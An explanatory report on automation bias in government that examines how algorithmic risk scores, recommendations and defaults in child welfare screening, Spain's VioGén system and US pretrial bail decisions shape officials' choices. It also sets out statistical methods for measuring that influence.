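# Automation bias in government: how AI advice changes the options officials consider and choose

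## How AI advice enters an official decision

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to fail to act without it, when other available evidence shows that this is wrong. Much of the research on it concerns pilots and doctors. It matters in government because public bodies now give officials software that scores cases, ranks options, recommends decisions or drafts policy advice, but leave the final decision to the official. How much control this gives the official in practice depends on how the advice reaches her and what she does with it.

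The child protection hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone such as a teacher or relative phones to report suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener records the allegation, checks the names against county records and runs the tool, a statistical model that turns hundreds of items of administrative data into a score from 1 to 20. The screener recommends for or against an investigation, and a supervisor decides. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) watched two supervisors make 14 decisions with the tool in a total of an hour and a half, or between six and seven minutes per decision. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports a workload of more than 80 decisions a day.

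The number is a score, meaning a tool's prediction about a case with no action attached. It estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. Allegheny County's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it more loosely as the likelihood of harm, but a child can come to harm without being removed. The 1–20 scale also doesn't show how unevenly the risk rises. In a Colorado county with a similar tool, a score of 1 meant a chance of removal below 0.5 percent, a 15 meant 14 percent and a 20 meant 48 percent. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports that staff there seem to have discussed only the 1–20 number.

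A recommendation is an action the tool proposes, based on a score and a rule that somebody chose. In Allegheny, when the score is 18 or more and the household has a child under 16, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of the number, and the software preselects an investigation. When the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, it preselects the option not to investigate. A preselected outcome is a default, which takes effect unless the official changes it. An override is any decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. Supervisors can override the default, and the department says they regularly do. The cut-offs are policy, and the county has changed its policies over the years.

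### Two errors, and what does not count as one

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice despite evidence against it. An error of omission is missing a problem, or failing to act on it, because the tool did not flag it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) illustrates commission with patients who undergo needless tests because a diagnostic aid was wrong, and omission with pilots who let automated cues replace their own search for information.

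The Colorado hotline illustrates both errors. The score there is based mostly on the family's past dealings with the agency and does not take the caller's allegation into account. A child with no such history may therefore get a low score even when the caller clearly describes sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. A worker who relied on the score and did not send an investigator would commit an error of omission. A child from a family with a long record may get a high score even when nothing in the call meets the legal definition of abuse or neglect, and sending an investigator because of that score would be an error of commission. The agency trained its workers with examples like these before the trial of the tool began.

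An official who follows a wrong score shows automation bias only if information within their reach could have revealed the error. A high agreement rate, the share of decisions that match the tool's output for whatever reason, does not prove bias, because officials who use an accurate tool carefully will also agree with it often. The police in Durham, England, began using a model of reoffending risk in 2017 and frequently followed it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), treats this as a classic case of automation bias. On the definition used here, it would be one only if officers followed the model where other evidence contradicted it, and the briefing gives no evidence on whether they did.

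According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, automation bias persists with new AI tools, and its size and persistence appear to vary by task, interface and accountability. Its examples come from aviation, medical diagnosis, writing with a chatbot and an annotation task in which people corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra effort. None involves a public official deciding a case. The report also lists, among the gaps in the evidence, limited access to data on real use and a shortage of long-term studies.

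*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that audit software, uses three standard terms from human-factors research. Misuse is relying too much on an aid. Disuse is neglecting the aid, often because of false alarms. Appropriate reliance requires trust that matches the aid's actual reliability.

Grimon and Mills found something close to appropriate reliance in a public office. In their trial, which ran in the Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children, screening teams could look up scores only for a randomly chosen group of families. Children in that group later had 21 percent fewer injury-related hospitalisations. An index of several kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is barely significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.046). Yet the teams did not investigate more families overall, or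 more of the high-scoring children. Their notes suggest that when they had the score, they paid more attention to things it did not include, such as changes in the family's circumstances.

Under-reliance, the opposite failure, is rejecting or discounting automated advice that is correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues discuss it as algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it err. They point out that research on automation bias has mostly used diagnostic tasks, where a true answer exists and a person could in principle find it, while research on algorithm aversion has mostly used forecasts of what people will do. Many scores in public administration are such forecasts, which is a reason to watch for under-reliance at least as closely as for automation bias. In the Allegheny tool's early period, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the cases marked for mandatory investigation.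 That figure alone doesn't show whether they were under-relying on the tool or using good judgment. As De-Arteaga and colleagues note, a worker may trust the score entirely and still decide against it because a recent investigation or the content of the call matters more.

Selective adherence is following advice more readily when it matches what one already believes, including group stereotypes. An official who does this can agree with the advice at an ordinary rate overall and still treat two groups differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Kentucky bail decisions in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

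### Where a tool acts on the choice

An AI tool can shape a decision before the official reads any recommendation. It can affect the considered options, meaning those the official examines before choosing, out of all those available. A Colorado team that decides against an investigation can still send a family visitor, offer voluntary services or involve law enforcement. A score that bears only on whether to investigate may keep the discussion on that question, so nobody raises the milder measures. The order of a list has a similar effect when officials work from the top and run out of time.

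The same prediction can reach an official as a number, a recommended action or a preselected option. A recommendation singles out one option, and a default also puts that option into effect if the official does nothing. In the first years of Allegheny's child welfare screening tool, staff needed a supervisor's approval to screen out a case that scored 18 or more for placement outside the home, which made screening it out slower than sending it for investigation.

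*Sibyl* (2021), a study of screening in a Colorado county, records one to two minutes of discussion before each decision, without a model. An official with two minutes cannot check much of what a score summarises. When the score appears also matters. In the trial county, a team heard the whole allegation read aloud before anyone looked up the score, so each member could form a view unaided. If members had written their views down at that point, each would have been a first judgment, meaning an official's own decision or ordering recorded before the advice appears.

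### Three routes of influence

Advice can change what an official believes. The Colorado model's accuracy was 0.76 on the usual measure, meaning that if it was given one child who later went into foster care and one who did not, it assigned the higher risk to the first child about 76 times in 100. Its scores were useful but far from certain. Workers could have looked up nearly everything behind a score themselves, and it might have added little if they had an afternoon to read the file, but the teams had only minutes.

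AI advice can also reduce the effort an official puts into a decision. Once an answer is on the screen, the official may stop searching for reasons against it or for other options. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes people's preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. Saving effort is harmless, even welcome, if the official puts it into something better, but it does damage if the search just ends. Grimon and Mills think the effort was put to better use in Colorado, where workers seem to have spent less of it retrieving family history and more on weighing the current allegation against that history. One countermeasure is a forced alternative, a rule that the official must work out at least one option other than the recommended one before deciding.

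The last way AI advice influences a decision is through incentives. An official who makes a mistake can blame the tool if she followed it, but not if she overrode it. According to the EDPS briefing, operators may leave a system's output in place because they fear the consequences of overriding it, particularly if the recommendation later proves correct. Kawakami and colleagues interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in one Allegheny office and found that some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. These interviews establish that the pressure exists but provide little evidence of how common it is. Documented dissent, a written and retained record of disagreement with the tool or with the decision taken on its advice, can protect an official if her superiors do not hold the record against her.

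The three routes can produce identical decisions, so an agreement rate does not show which one led to a decision. But they need different remedies. Better figures on the model's accuracy will help an official who overestimates it, but not a supervisor who already doubts the score and follows it to stay out of trouble.

### Why following advice is not in itself anchoring

Anchoring means that a judgment stays too close to the first value or ordering seen. In a well-known demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 estimated 25 percent, and those who saw 65 estimated 45 percent. The number on the wheel was unrelated to the answer, so any influence it had on the estimates was an error.

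AI advice usually carries information. This is the core of Collins's argument, in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (2025), against a widely used experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, who showed online workers a model's predictions and asked them to predict whether students would pass a class. The experimenters told the workers that the model was 85 percent accurate and chose practice cases that matched this figure. In the second of their two experiments, the model was around 60 percent accurate on the main task. Workers who saw its predictions did worse than unaided workers on the cases where it was wrong, and the experimenters took this as evidence of anchoring. Collins replies that the workers had a sound reason to believe the model. To avoid all the errors it caused, they would have had to ignore it, and they would then have got wrong the cases where only the model was right.

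The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from the experiment. Suppose a worker thinks a student has a 40 percent chance of passing, and a model that is right 85 percent of the time, for passes and failures alike, predicts a pass. If the model's errors are independent of the worker's evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 0.40 to 0.60 by 0.85 to 0.15, which raises the chance of a pass to 79 percent, so the worker should change her mind. If the model is right only 60 percent of the time, the chance of a pass rises to 50 percent, and the choice to follow the advice is arbitrary. An observer who sees only that the worker followed the advice cannot tell which case applied.

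Collins argues that people more often depart too much from good advice than too little. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone, though creative tasks were an exception. This finding applies only partly to public offices. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers who saw the algorithm's score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone. Their estimate comes from a simulation because leaving decisions to the algorithm alone was legally and practically impossible. The workers had heard the allegation, which the model had not processed.

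Officials can still anchor on AI advice. An official may stay close to a score after learning that its inputs were wrong, or favour the first item on a list whose order means nothing. But identifying anchoring requires a standard for how far the official should have moved from the advice, and setting that standard requires knowing how accurate the tool is on similar cases.

### What is different about a public body

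Many legal systems require public authorities to give reasons for their decisions. An official who follows a score still owes the family a reason they can dispute, and the score itself is of little help in giving one. The Colorado workers knew the model's inputs but were not told why a particular score was high or low. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that some of its staff reran the tool with slightly altered data to find out how it worked.

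People affected by an official decision cannot go to a competing agency for a different one. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. They could not get other grades from another regulator. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm, so its work was not human review, which here means examination of a tool's output by a person with the power to change the outcome. When an agency screens out a hotline report about a family, the family often never learns of the report and so may not know that there was a decision.

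*A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions* (2022) describes most American child welfare agencies as underfunded, understaffed and overburdened. In NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, Erin Dalton, the director of Allegheny County's human services department, cites 14,000 to 16,000 child welfare decisions a year, made on very imperfect information. She offers this as an argument for the county's AI tool, but it is equally a reason to doubt that staff can check the tool's output in every case.

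Officials can face public blame for erring in either direction. Kawakami and colleagues describe screeners as caught between erring towards the child's safety and erring towards keeping the family together. If a child dies after a decision not to investigate, there may be an inquiry, and a supervisor who overrode a high score would find it harder to defend the decision than one who followed a low score. Accountability can also make officials more careful, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. Its effect probably depends largely on whether superiors ask officials to justify every decision or only those that depart from the tool's advice.

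## Measuring whether the advice changes decisions

Advice has changed a decision only if the official would have decided differently without it. The agreement rate, which is how often the final decision matches the tool's output, doesn't measure this. It is the easiest figure for an agency to collect because the software already stores both the output and the decision.

### Spain's 95 percent

Police in most of Spain use VioGén, a system that the interior ministry launched in 2007 to follow cases of violence against women by partners or former partners. When a woman files a complaint, an officer completes an online form, marking each of several dozen risk indicators as present or absent. A formula adds up the weighted answers and assigns a default risk level, one of five from "unappreciated" to "extreme". Each level has its own police protection measures, from occasional phone calls at the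 low level to a permanent guard at the extreme level.

At the end of the form, the software asks whether the officer agrees with the result. In *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (2018), a monograph published by the ministry, González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas put agreement at around 95 percent, citing a 2014 work by Jorge Zurita Bayona, who also contributed to the monograph. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, gives the same figure and cites the same work. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) attributes the figure to "a 2014 study", so all three publications appear to rely on one source.

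The 95 percent figure is also old. It describes officers who used a form that the ministry retired years ago, so it is not evidence of how officers use the present one. The ministry introduced new forms in 2016 and again in 2019, when it added a separate calculation of the risk of homicide. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción no 1/2025 de la SES* (2025) then replaced the 2019 protocol, and the Ministerio del Interior's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025), with data to the end of October 2025, refers to the system as VioGén-2.

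The sources differ on whether officers could lower the level. According to Eticas, they could only raise it by hand, and AlgorithmWatch mentions only increases. The 2018 monograph describes officers choosing whatever level they think appropriate and giving their reasons, and it doesn't mention a limit. Either the limit came later or the monograph left it out. If officers can only raise the level, an officer who thinks it is too high cannot record her disagreement and is counted as agreeing.

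The 95 percent figure does not establish Eticas's conclusion that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and let the system decide for them, though they may well do so. The officer and the formula work from the same answers, so they will often reach the same level independently. Disagreeing also takes more effort than agreeing, because the officer has to give reasons. An officer who wants a higher level can get one by marking another indicator as present, and the software then records that she agreed with a result she shaped herself.

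Some matches would occur by chance. In 2021, 87 percent of active cases were at the two lowest levels. Officers who assigned levels at random, in the same proportions as the system, would have matched it about 39 percent of the time.

An agreement rate also leaves out the score's effect on anyone who uses it later. AlgorithmWatch describes a woman in Castellón who reported her husband's threats in February 2018. The police assessed the risk as low. A judge, relying partly on that assessment, refused to bar the husband from seeing the couple's two daughters. The husband killed both daughters that September. Police agreement statistics could not have captured the score's effect on the judge.

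From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but a count of those changes would be as ambiguous as the Spanish figure. It is also hard to name a later event that would prove a profile wrong. Researchers would have to decide what makes a profile correct before they could tell when clerks were right to accept one.

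### Showing the advice in some cases and withholding it in others

The most direct way to find out what officials would have done without the advice is to withhold it at random. The tool still produces its output for every case, but the official sees it only in some of them. The effect of the advice is then

effect = share of decisions matching the tool when it is shown − share matching when it is withheld.

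*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool that many American courts use, scores the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. Its nine inputs are the person's age and facts about their criminal history. A locally chosen formula turns the scores into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail.

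The trial covered 1,891 first arrests. The percentages below follow from its published counts.

| | Advice withheld (943 cases) | Advice shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

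Judges who never saw the tool's recommendation matched it in 70 percent of cases. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the effect is probably real but small. An observer who saw only the right-hand column might wrongly conclude that the tool guided three decisions in four.

In the last row, the overall share of cash bail hardly moved because two opposite shifts almost cancelled out. Judges set cash bail more often where the tool recommended it and less often where it did not. An agency that monitored only the overall share would have wrongly concluded that the tool had no influence. Agencies should therefore calculate the effect separately for each recommendation.

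### Following correct advice and following wrong advice

An effect of 5.6 points can be good or bad, depending on which advice the officials followed. Where the right answer is known, an agency can calculate two rates:

rate of following correct advice = correct advice followed / all correct advice

rate of following wrong advice = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice.

In an invented example, two offices each handle 100 cases, each with two possible decisions, using a tool that is right in 80 of them. The first office follows the tool in 78 of the 80 cases where it is right and in 12 of the 20 where it is wrong. The second follows it in 72 of the 80 and 18 of the 20. Both offices have an agreement rate of 90 percent, but the first decides 86 cases correctly and the second only 74, fewer than the 80 it would have got right by always following the tool. The agreement rate doesn't show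 that the second office rejects correct advice more often (under-reliance) and also follows wrong advice more often (automation bias).

Even the rate at which officials follow wrong advice needs to be compared with how often officials make the same error without seeing the advice. Officials and tools often make the same mistakes because both work from the same incomplete file. If 60 percent of officials follow a piece of wrong advice, but 45 percent of those who never saw it make the same error, the advice accounts for only 15 percentage points.

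### Measuring how far an estimate moves

Many officials first estimate something, such as a probability or an amount of money, and decide afterwards. An agency that records the estimate before and after the official sees the tool's figure can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

If a caseworker puts a risk at 30 percent, sees the tool's estimate of 70 percent and settles on 50, the weight is (50 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.5, so she moved halfway to the tool's estimate. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. A negative value means she moved away from the advice, and a value above 1 means she went past it.

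The measure can detect influence that a yes-or-no decision does not show. If the office investigates only when the estimate is above 60 percent, this caseworker would not investigate before or after seeing the tool's figure, even though her estimate rose by 20 points. In another case, a rise of that size could change the decision.

The formula divides by zero when the advice equals the first estimate. When the two are close, small changes can produce large weights. For example, an official who moves from 68 to 72 after advice of 70 has a weight of 2. An agency should also look at the whole distribution of weights, because a mean of 0.5 may come from an office where everyone moves halfway or from one where half the staff copy the tool and half ignore it.

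A high weight is evidence of anchoring only if the tool was not accurate enough to deserve it.

### Measuring changes in a ranking

When officials put options in order, the obvious check is whether their first choice matches the tool's. This can miss most of what the advice did. Kendall's tau compares two complete orderings by looking at every possible pair of options. A pair is concordant if both orderings put the same option ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With no ties,

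tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs.

It runs from 1, for identical orders, to −1, for exactly reversed ones.

In an invented example, an official ranks five proposals in the order A, B, C, D, E before seeing any advice. The tool ranks them D, A, B, E, C. After seeing the tool's ranking, the official settles on A, D, B, C, E. The five proposals form ten pairs.

| Pair | Ahead in the tool's order | Ahead in the official's first order | Ahead in the final order |
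|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | A |
| A and C | A | A | A |
| A and D | D | A | A |
| A and E | A | A | A |
| B and C | B | B | B |
| B and D | D | B | D |
| B and E | B | B | B |
| C and D | D | C | D |
| C and E | E | C | C |
| D and E | D | D | D |

The official's first order agrees with the tool's on six pairs and disagrees on four, so tau is (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2. The final order agrees on eight and disagrees on two, so tau is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. The official moved closer to the tool's order by lifting D from fourth place to second, past B and C.

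Comparing only the top choices would miss this change. The official ranks A first both before and after the advice, and the tool ranks D first, so the agency would record the same disagreement both times. But if the agency can fund two proposals, the advice has replaced B with D.

Kendall's tau counts a swap at the bottom of the list the same as a swap at the top, although a swap at the top usually matters more. An agency that funds two proposals should therefore also record how often the advice changes which two it funds. The agency also needs a comparison group that reconsiders its rankings without advice, because people change their minds on reflection, and some of those changes will happen to bring their rankings closer to the tool's.

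### Human alone, human with AI, and AI alone

Of these measures, only the two rates of following show whether decisions got better, and calculating them requires knowing the right answers, which courts and agencies often don't. A judge can find out whether a person who was released came back to court, but not what would have happened without cash bail in a case where the judge set it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

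Ben-Michael and colleagues, a team that includes the political scientist Kosuke Imai, developed a way round it. They compare three ways of deciding, namely a human alone, a human with AI advice, and the AI alone. A decision counts as correct if it fits what the person would do after release without cash bail. One type of error is a false negative, where the judge releases someone who then misses court or commits a crime. The other is a false positive, where the judge demands cash bail from someone who would have caused no trouble. The overall loss is

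loss = share of false negatives + w × share of false positives,

where w is how bad a needless demand for cash bail is compared with a mistaken release. If the two are equally bad, w is 1 and the loss is simply the share of wrong decisions.

The share of false positives is unknown, but the difference between the two groups of cases is not. Because chance decided which judges' cases came with advice, the proportion of people who would cause no trouble should be the same in both groups, apart from random variation. Judges either release these people, which is visible, or demand cash bail from them, which is a false positive. If the advice leads judges to release two more of them per hundred cases, false positives must have fallen by two per hundred. So

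change in loss = change in false negatives − w × change in correct releases,

and everything on the right-hand side is observable.

For example, suppose that judges in each group release 750 of 1,000 people. Without advice, 150 of those released miss court and 600 return. With advice, 130 miss court and 620 return. False negatives fall by 2 percentage points and correct releases rise by 2, so with w at 1 the share of wrong decisions falls by 4 points. This calculation doesn't require guessing what the 250 detained people in each group would have done if released.

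The calculation assumes that advice affects the outcome only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if, for example, judges told defendants their risk scores and this changed how the defendants behaved. The calculation also assumes that advice in one case does not affect decisions in others. The researchers used only first arrests to make this second assumption more plausible.

In Dane County, the recommendations did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions, false negatives or false positives, whether the outcome measured was missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The judges' decisions had moved closer to the tool's recommendations without a detectable gain or loss in accuracy. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the estimates as relatively precise, but they used interim data and present the results as an illustration of the method, so these are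 not the trial's final results.

The comparison with the AI alone is harder, since no court let the tool decide. Where judge and tool agree, they make the same errors, which cancel out in the comparison. Where the tool recommended cash bail and the judge released the person, the outcome is known. But where the tool recommended release and the judge demanded cash bail, which happened in between 7 and 10 percent of cases, no one knows what would have happened if the person had been released. The researchers therefore calculated a range from the best and worst outcomes the data allowed in these cases. Even with this uncertainty, the tool alone would clearly have produced more false positives than the judges did, with or without its advice. For new violent crime, it would also have made more errors overall. Dane County's decisions would therefore have been worse if judges had always followed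 the tool.

### The Utah trial

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report a larger trial of the same assessment, covering 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Utah's judges made the decision from a file, without a hearing, and saw little more than the charges, a short sworn statement from the police and any criminal records they looked up. Defendants were randomly assigned to have the assessment added to their files or not, and stayed in the same group for any later arrests.

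Judges in Utah were harsher than the tool, the reverse of the pattern in Dane County. Utah judges demanded cash bail when the tool recommended release, or would have, in 52.7 percent of cases without the assessment and 46.1 percent of cases with it. Together with the other published shares, these figures imply that agreement between the judges and the tool rose from about 42 to about 48 percent. Agreement was far lower than in Dane County, but showing the advice had about the same size of effect. Measuring influence by agreement alone would therefore make the Utah judges seem much more independent of the tool than the Dane County judges.

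Imai and colleagues also question what should count as a correct decision. A risk score predicts what happens if the court does nothing. It does not show whether cash bail would stop a person from reoffending, make no difference, or make reoffending more likely. In the last two cases, demanding bail prevents nothing, even if the score was right that the person was high-risk. The researchers propose weighing what would happen under each possible decision, and they report that this can lead to different conclusions about a tool. Their approach requires stronger assumptions, in particular that the researchers know everything relevant that the judge knew. That assumption is more credible in Utah than in most places because they obtained the files that the judges had read.

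An agency has to choose what counts as a correct decision before it measures anything. If a child protection office defines a correct decision as investigating families who would otherwise lose a child to foster care, it will reward staff for predicting removals, whether or not an investigation helps.

### A measurement plan for an agency

The best time to start measuring is before staff see the tool. For a few months, the agency can run it in the background on real cases and store the output without displaying it. This baseline shows how often officials already match the tool, and how accurate the tool is where outcomes become known. It cannot show the effect of the advice, because a rise in agreement after the launch could also come from new staff, a new policy or a different mix of cases. An agency that has already introduced its tool should go straight to withholding the advice.

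Randomly withholding the advice in some cases directly measures its effect on decisions. The agency needs to decide in advance which decisions it will compare, and it needs enough of them. Dane County's 1,891 cases gave a standard error of 2 percentage points. With 400 cases, the standard error would have been more than 4 points, and the observed change of 5.6 points could easily have been due to chance. Comparing the effect across groups of people, to look for selective adherence, requires even more cases.

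Staff who see the advice in some cases may learn its pattern and apply it to the rest, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Assigning whole teams to work with or without the advice reduces this problem but requires a larger trial. Withholding the advice also cannot show why officials changed their decisions.

Some agencies will feel unable to withhold the advice in any case. Eticas cites researchers who consider a control group for VioGén impossible on legal, ethical and social grounds. The Colorado child protection trial shows that such objections do not always prevail, even when the stakes are high. If an agency can't withhold the advice, it can have officials record a first judgment in every case and see the advice immediately afterwards. It can then calculate the weight of advice or the change in tau without denying anyone the tool. But it can't separate the effect of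 the advice from the effect of reconsidering the case, and officials who have written down a judgment first may use the advice differently from those who have not.

Planting wrong advice tests only whether staff notice an error when the file contains the evidence to reveal it. The agency prepares practice cases with agreed answers and gives some staff correct advice, some wrong advice and some none. It needs the group without advice to see how many people would have made the planted error anyway. If twenty officials each receive five wrong recommendations, the agency gets 100 observations, enough to estimate how often staff follow wrong advice to within about 10 percentage points. The margin is somewhat wider in practice because each person's answers resemble one another. These cases belong in a test system, where a missed error harms nobody.

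A test with planted errors cannot show how often staff follow wrong advice in their daily work. Staff who know they are being tested may read more carefully than they do at the end of a shift, and the test includes only errors that somebody thought of. If it contains many more errors than the real tool makes, staff will become more suspicious than usual.

Whichever methods it uses, the agency should store each decision with the version of the tool and the rules for changing its output. It should repeat the measurements after any major change to the tool or the rules. Otherwise it may quote a figure for a system that no longer exists, as people do when they cite Spain's 95 percent figure.

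## Choosing between a score, a recommendation and a default

In the trials in Dane County and Utah, judges saw the risk scores and the recommendation together, so the results can't show which of the two influenced their decisions. An agency needs to know this before it chooses between a score, a recommendation and a default. Adding a recommendation makes no difference if officials respond only to the information in the score. But if they also respond to the recommendation itself, whoever sets its cut-off can affect outcomes without changing the model.

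### Kentucky adds a recommendation to an existing score

Kentucky's judges had risk scores for years before the state added a recommendation about what to do with them. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines what happened after that change.

After an arrest, a pretrial officer, who worked for the court, interviewed the defendant and completed a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a prior misdemeanour conviction added two. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within 24 hours, the officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The officer could mention the risk level but not the points behind it. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail.

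House Bill 463, a state law that took effect on June 8, 2011, recommended release without money bail for all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason, and a couple of words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

The law was a large change from existing practice. About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32 percent of defendants without money bail. A recommendation that matched this practice would have covered only scores below 4. The legislature chose to cover scores below 14, a cutoff that the risk model did not determine.

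Albright used about 131,000 cases from March 18, 2011 to the end of June 2013, when the checklist and the three risk levels did not change. The same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright left those offences out because this requirement would have changed the mix of cases.

### The comparison with high-risk cases

Judges might have become more lenient in the summer of 2011 for reasons unrelated to the recommendation. High-risk cases offer a check, because the law recommended nothing for them. The estimate is

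effect = change in lenient decisions at low and moderate risk − change in lenient decisions at high risk,

where a lenient decision is one that requires no money for release. On this measure, lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points from a starting share of 31 percent, an increase of roughly half. The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

The method assumes that the two groups would have kept moving in parallel without the law. They did move in parallel before it, but Albright has less than three months of data from that period.

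### The comparison at the cut-off

A defendant with a risk score of 13 is nearly as risky as one with a score of 14, but after June 2011 the recommendation covered only the defendant with 13. At this boundary, the chance of a lenient decision was 12.7 percentage points higher for defendants on the moderate-risk side.

The recommendation accounts for only part of that gap. The officer's label also changed at the line, from "moderate" to "high", and defendants just above it were more likely to have a prior felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that from the new gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Judges were lenient in only 16 percent of cases with a score of 14, so 6.2 percentage points is a relative increase of about 40 percent.

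### Separating the recommendation from the score

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional on the phone calls. Some of the apparent effect could therefore come from judges who were hearing the risk level for the first time.

To find out how common this was, Albright looked at the lower boundary, between 5 and 6 points, where the label changes from "low" to "moderate" but the recommendation stays the same. The "low" label raised the chance of a lenient decision by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it. If all judges react to the label the same way once they hear it, they must have been using risk levels in 80 percent of cases (7.9 / 9.9) before the law.

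The other 20 percent determine the correction:

effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.20 × effect of the label "moderate" instead of "high".

The label's effect at that boundary is unknown, but it is at most 8.1 points (6.5 / 0.80), because the old gap of 6.5 points included 80 percent of it. This assumes that a felony record does not make judges more lenient. The recommendation alone therefore accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40 percent in these marginal cases.

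As a simpler check, Albright examined cases in which the defendant faced only a misdemeanour charge and scored zero on the checklist. Any judge could tell that these defendants were low risk, so the label "low" gave them no new information. Lenient decisions still rose by about 15 points.

| Cases | Lenient decisions before, or without, the recommendation | Rise | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
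| All low and moderate risk | 31% | about 15 points | about 50% |
| At the cut-off, uncorrected | 16% | 6.2 points | about 40% |
| At the cut-off, recommendation alone | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 points | 30–40% |
| Misdemeanour and zero points | 66% | about 15 points | about 22% |

The 30–40 percent range understates the uncertainty in the estimate. It reflects what is unknown about the label's effect but leaves out sampling error, which is considerable because so few cases predate the law. The estimate has also fallen between drafts, from 50 percent in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) to 40 percent in a later version. The older figure still appears elsewhere, for instance in *Who decides* (McKay, 2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works. In every version, the recommendation had an effect of its own.

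At the lower boundary, defendants with 5 and 6 points were almost equally risky and had the same recommendation, yet the label "low" made a lenient decision 9.9 percentage points more likely. That effect was larger than the recommendation's effect at the upper boundary. An agency that shows officials "low", "moderate" and "high" without any recommendation therefore still influences their decisions by where it sets the cutoffs.

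### Blame as an explanation

Albright argues that the recommendation changed how much blame judges would face for a mistake, even if it gave them no new information about risk. The public can see a mistaken release but not a needless detention. When the recommendation is to release, part of the blame for a bad outcome moves from the judge to the legislature that wrote the recommendation.

In Albright's model, a judge demands money when

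chance of misconduct × cost of being blamed for it > chance of detention × cost of detaining.

In an invented example, a defendant has a 20 percent chance of misconduct if released and a 50 percent chance of staying in jail if the judge demands money. If the judge gives blame for misconduct a weight of 3 and detention a weight of 1, the weighted risk is 0.6 for release (0.2 × 3) and 0.5 for demanding money (0.5 × 1), so the judge demands money. If a recommendation reduces the weight of blame to 2, the weighted risk of release falls to 0.4 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the judge still estimates the chance of misconduct at 20 percent.

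The direct evidence for this account is anecdotal. Albright mentions New York judges who said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. After a man released on low bail in Milwaukee killed someone, the district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

The Kentucky data are good evidence against the view that recommendations only convey information. They are weaker evidence that blame explains the effect, because other explanations also fit. The recommendation was set by statute, and judges may have followed it out of respect for the law. The statute also made disagreeing slightly harder, since a judge who wanted money bail now had to give a reason. A vendor's software that displays "release recommended" would lack this legal authority and might have a much smaller effect.

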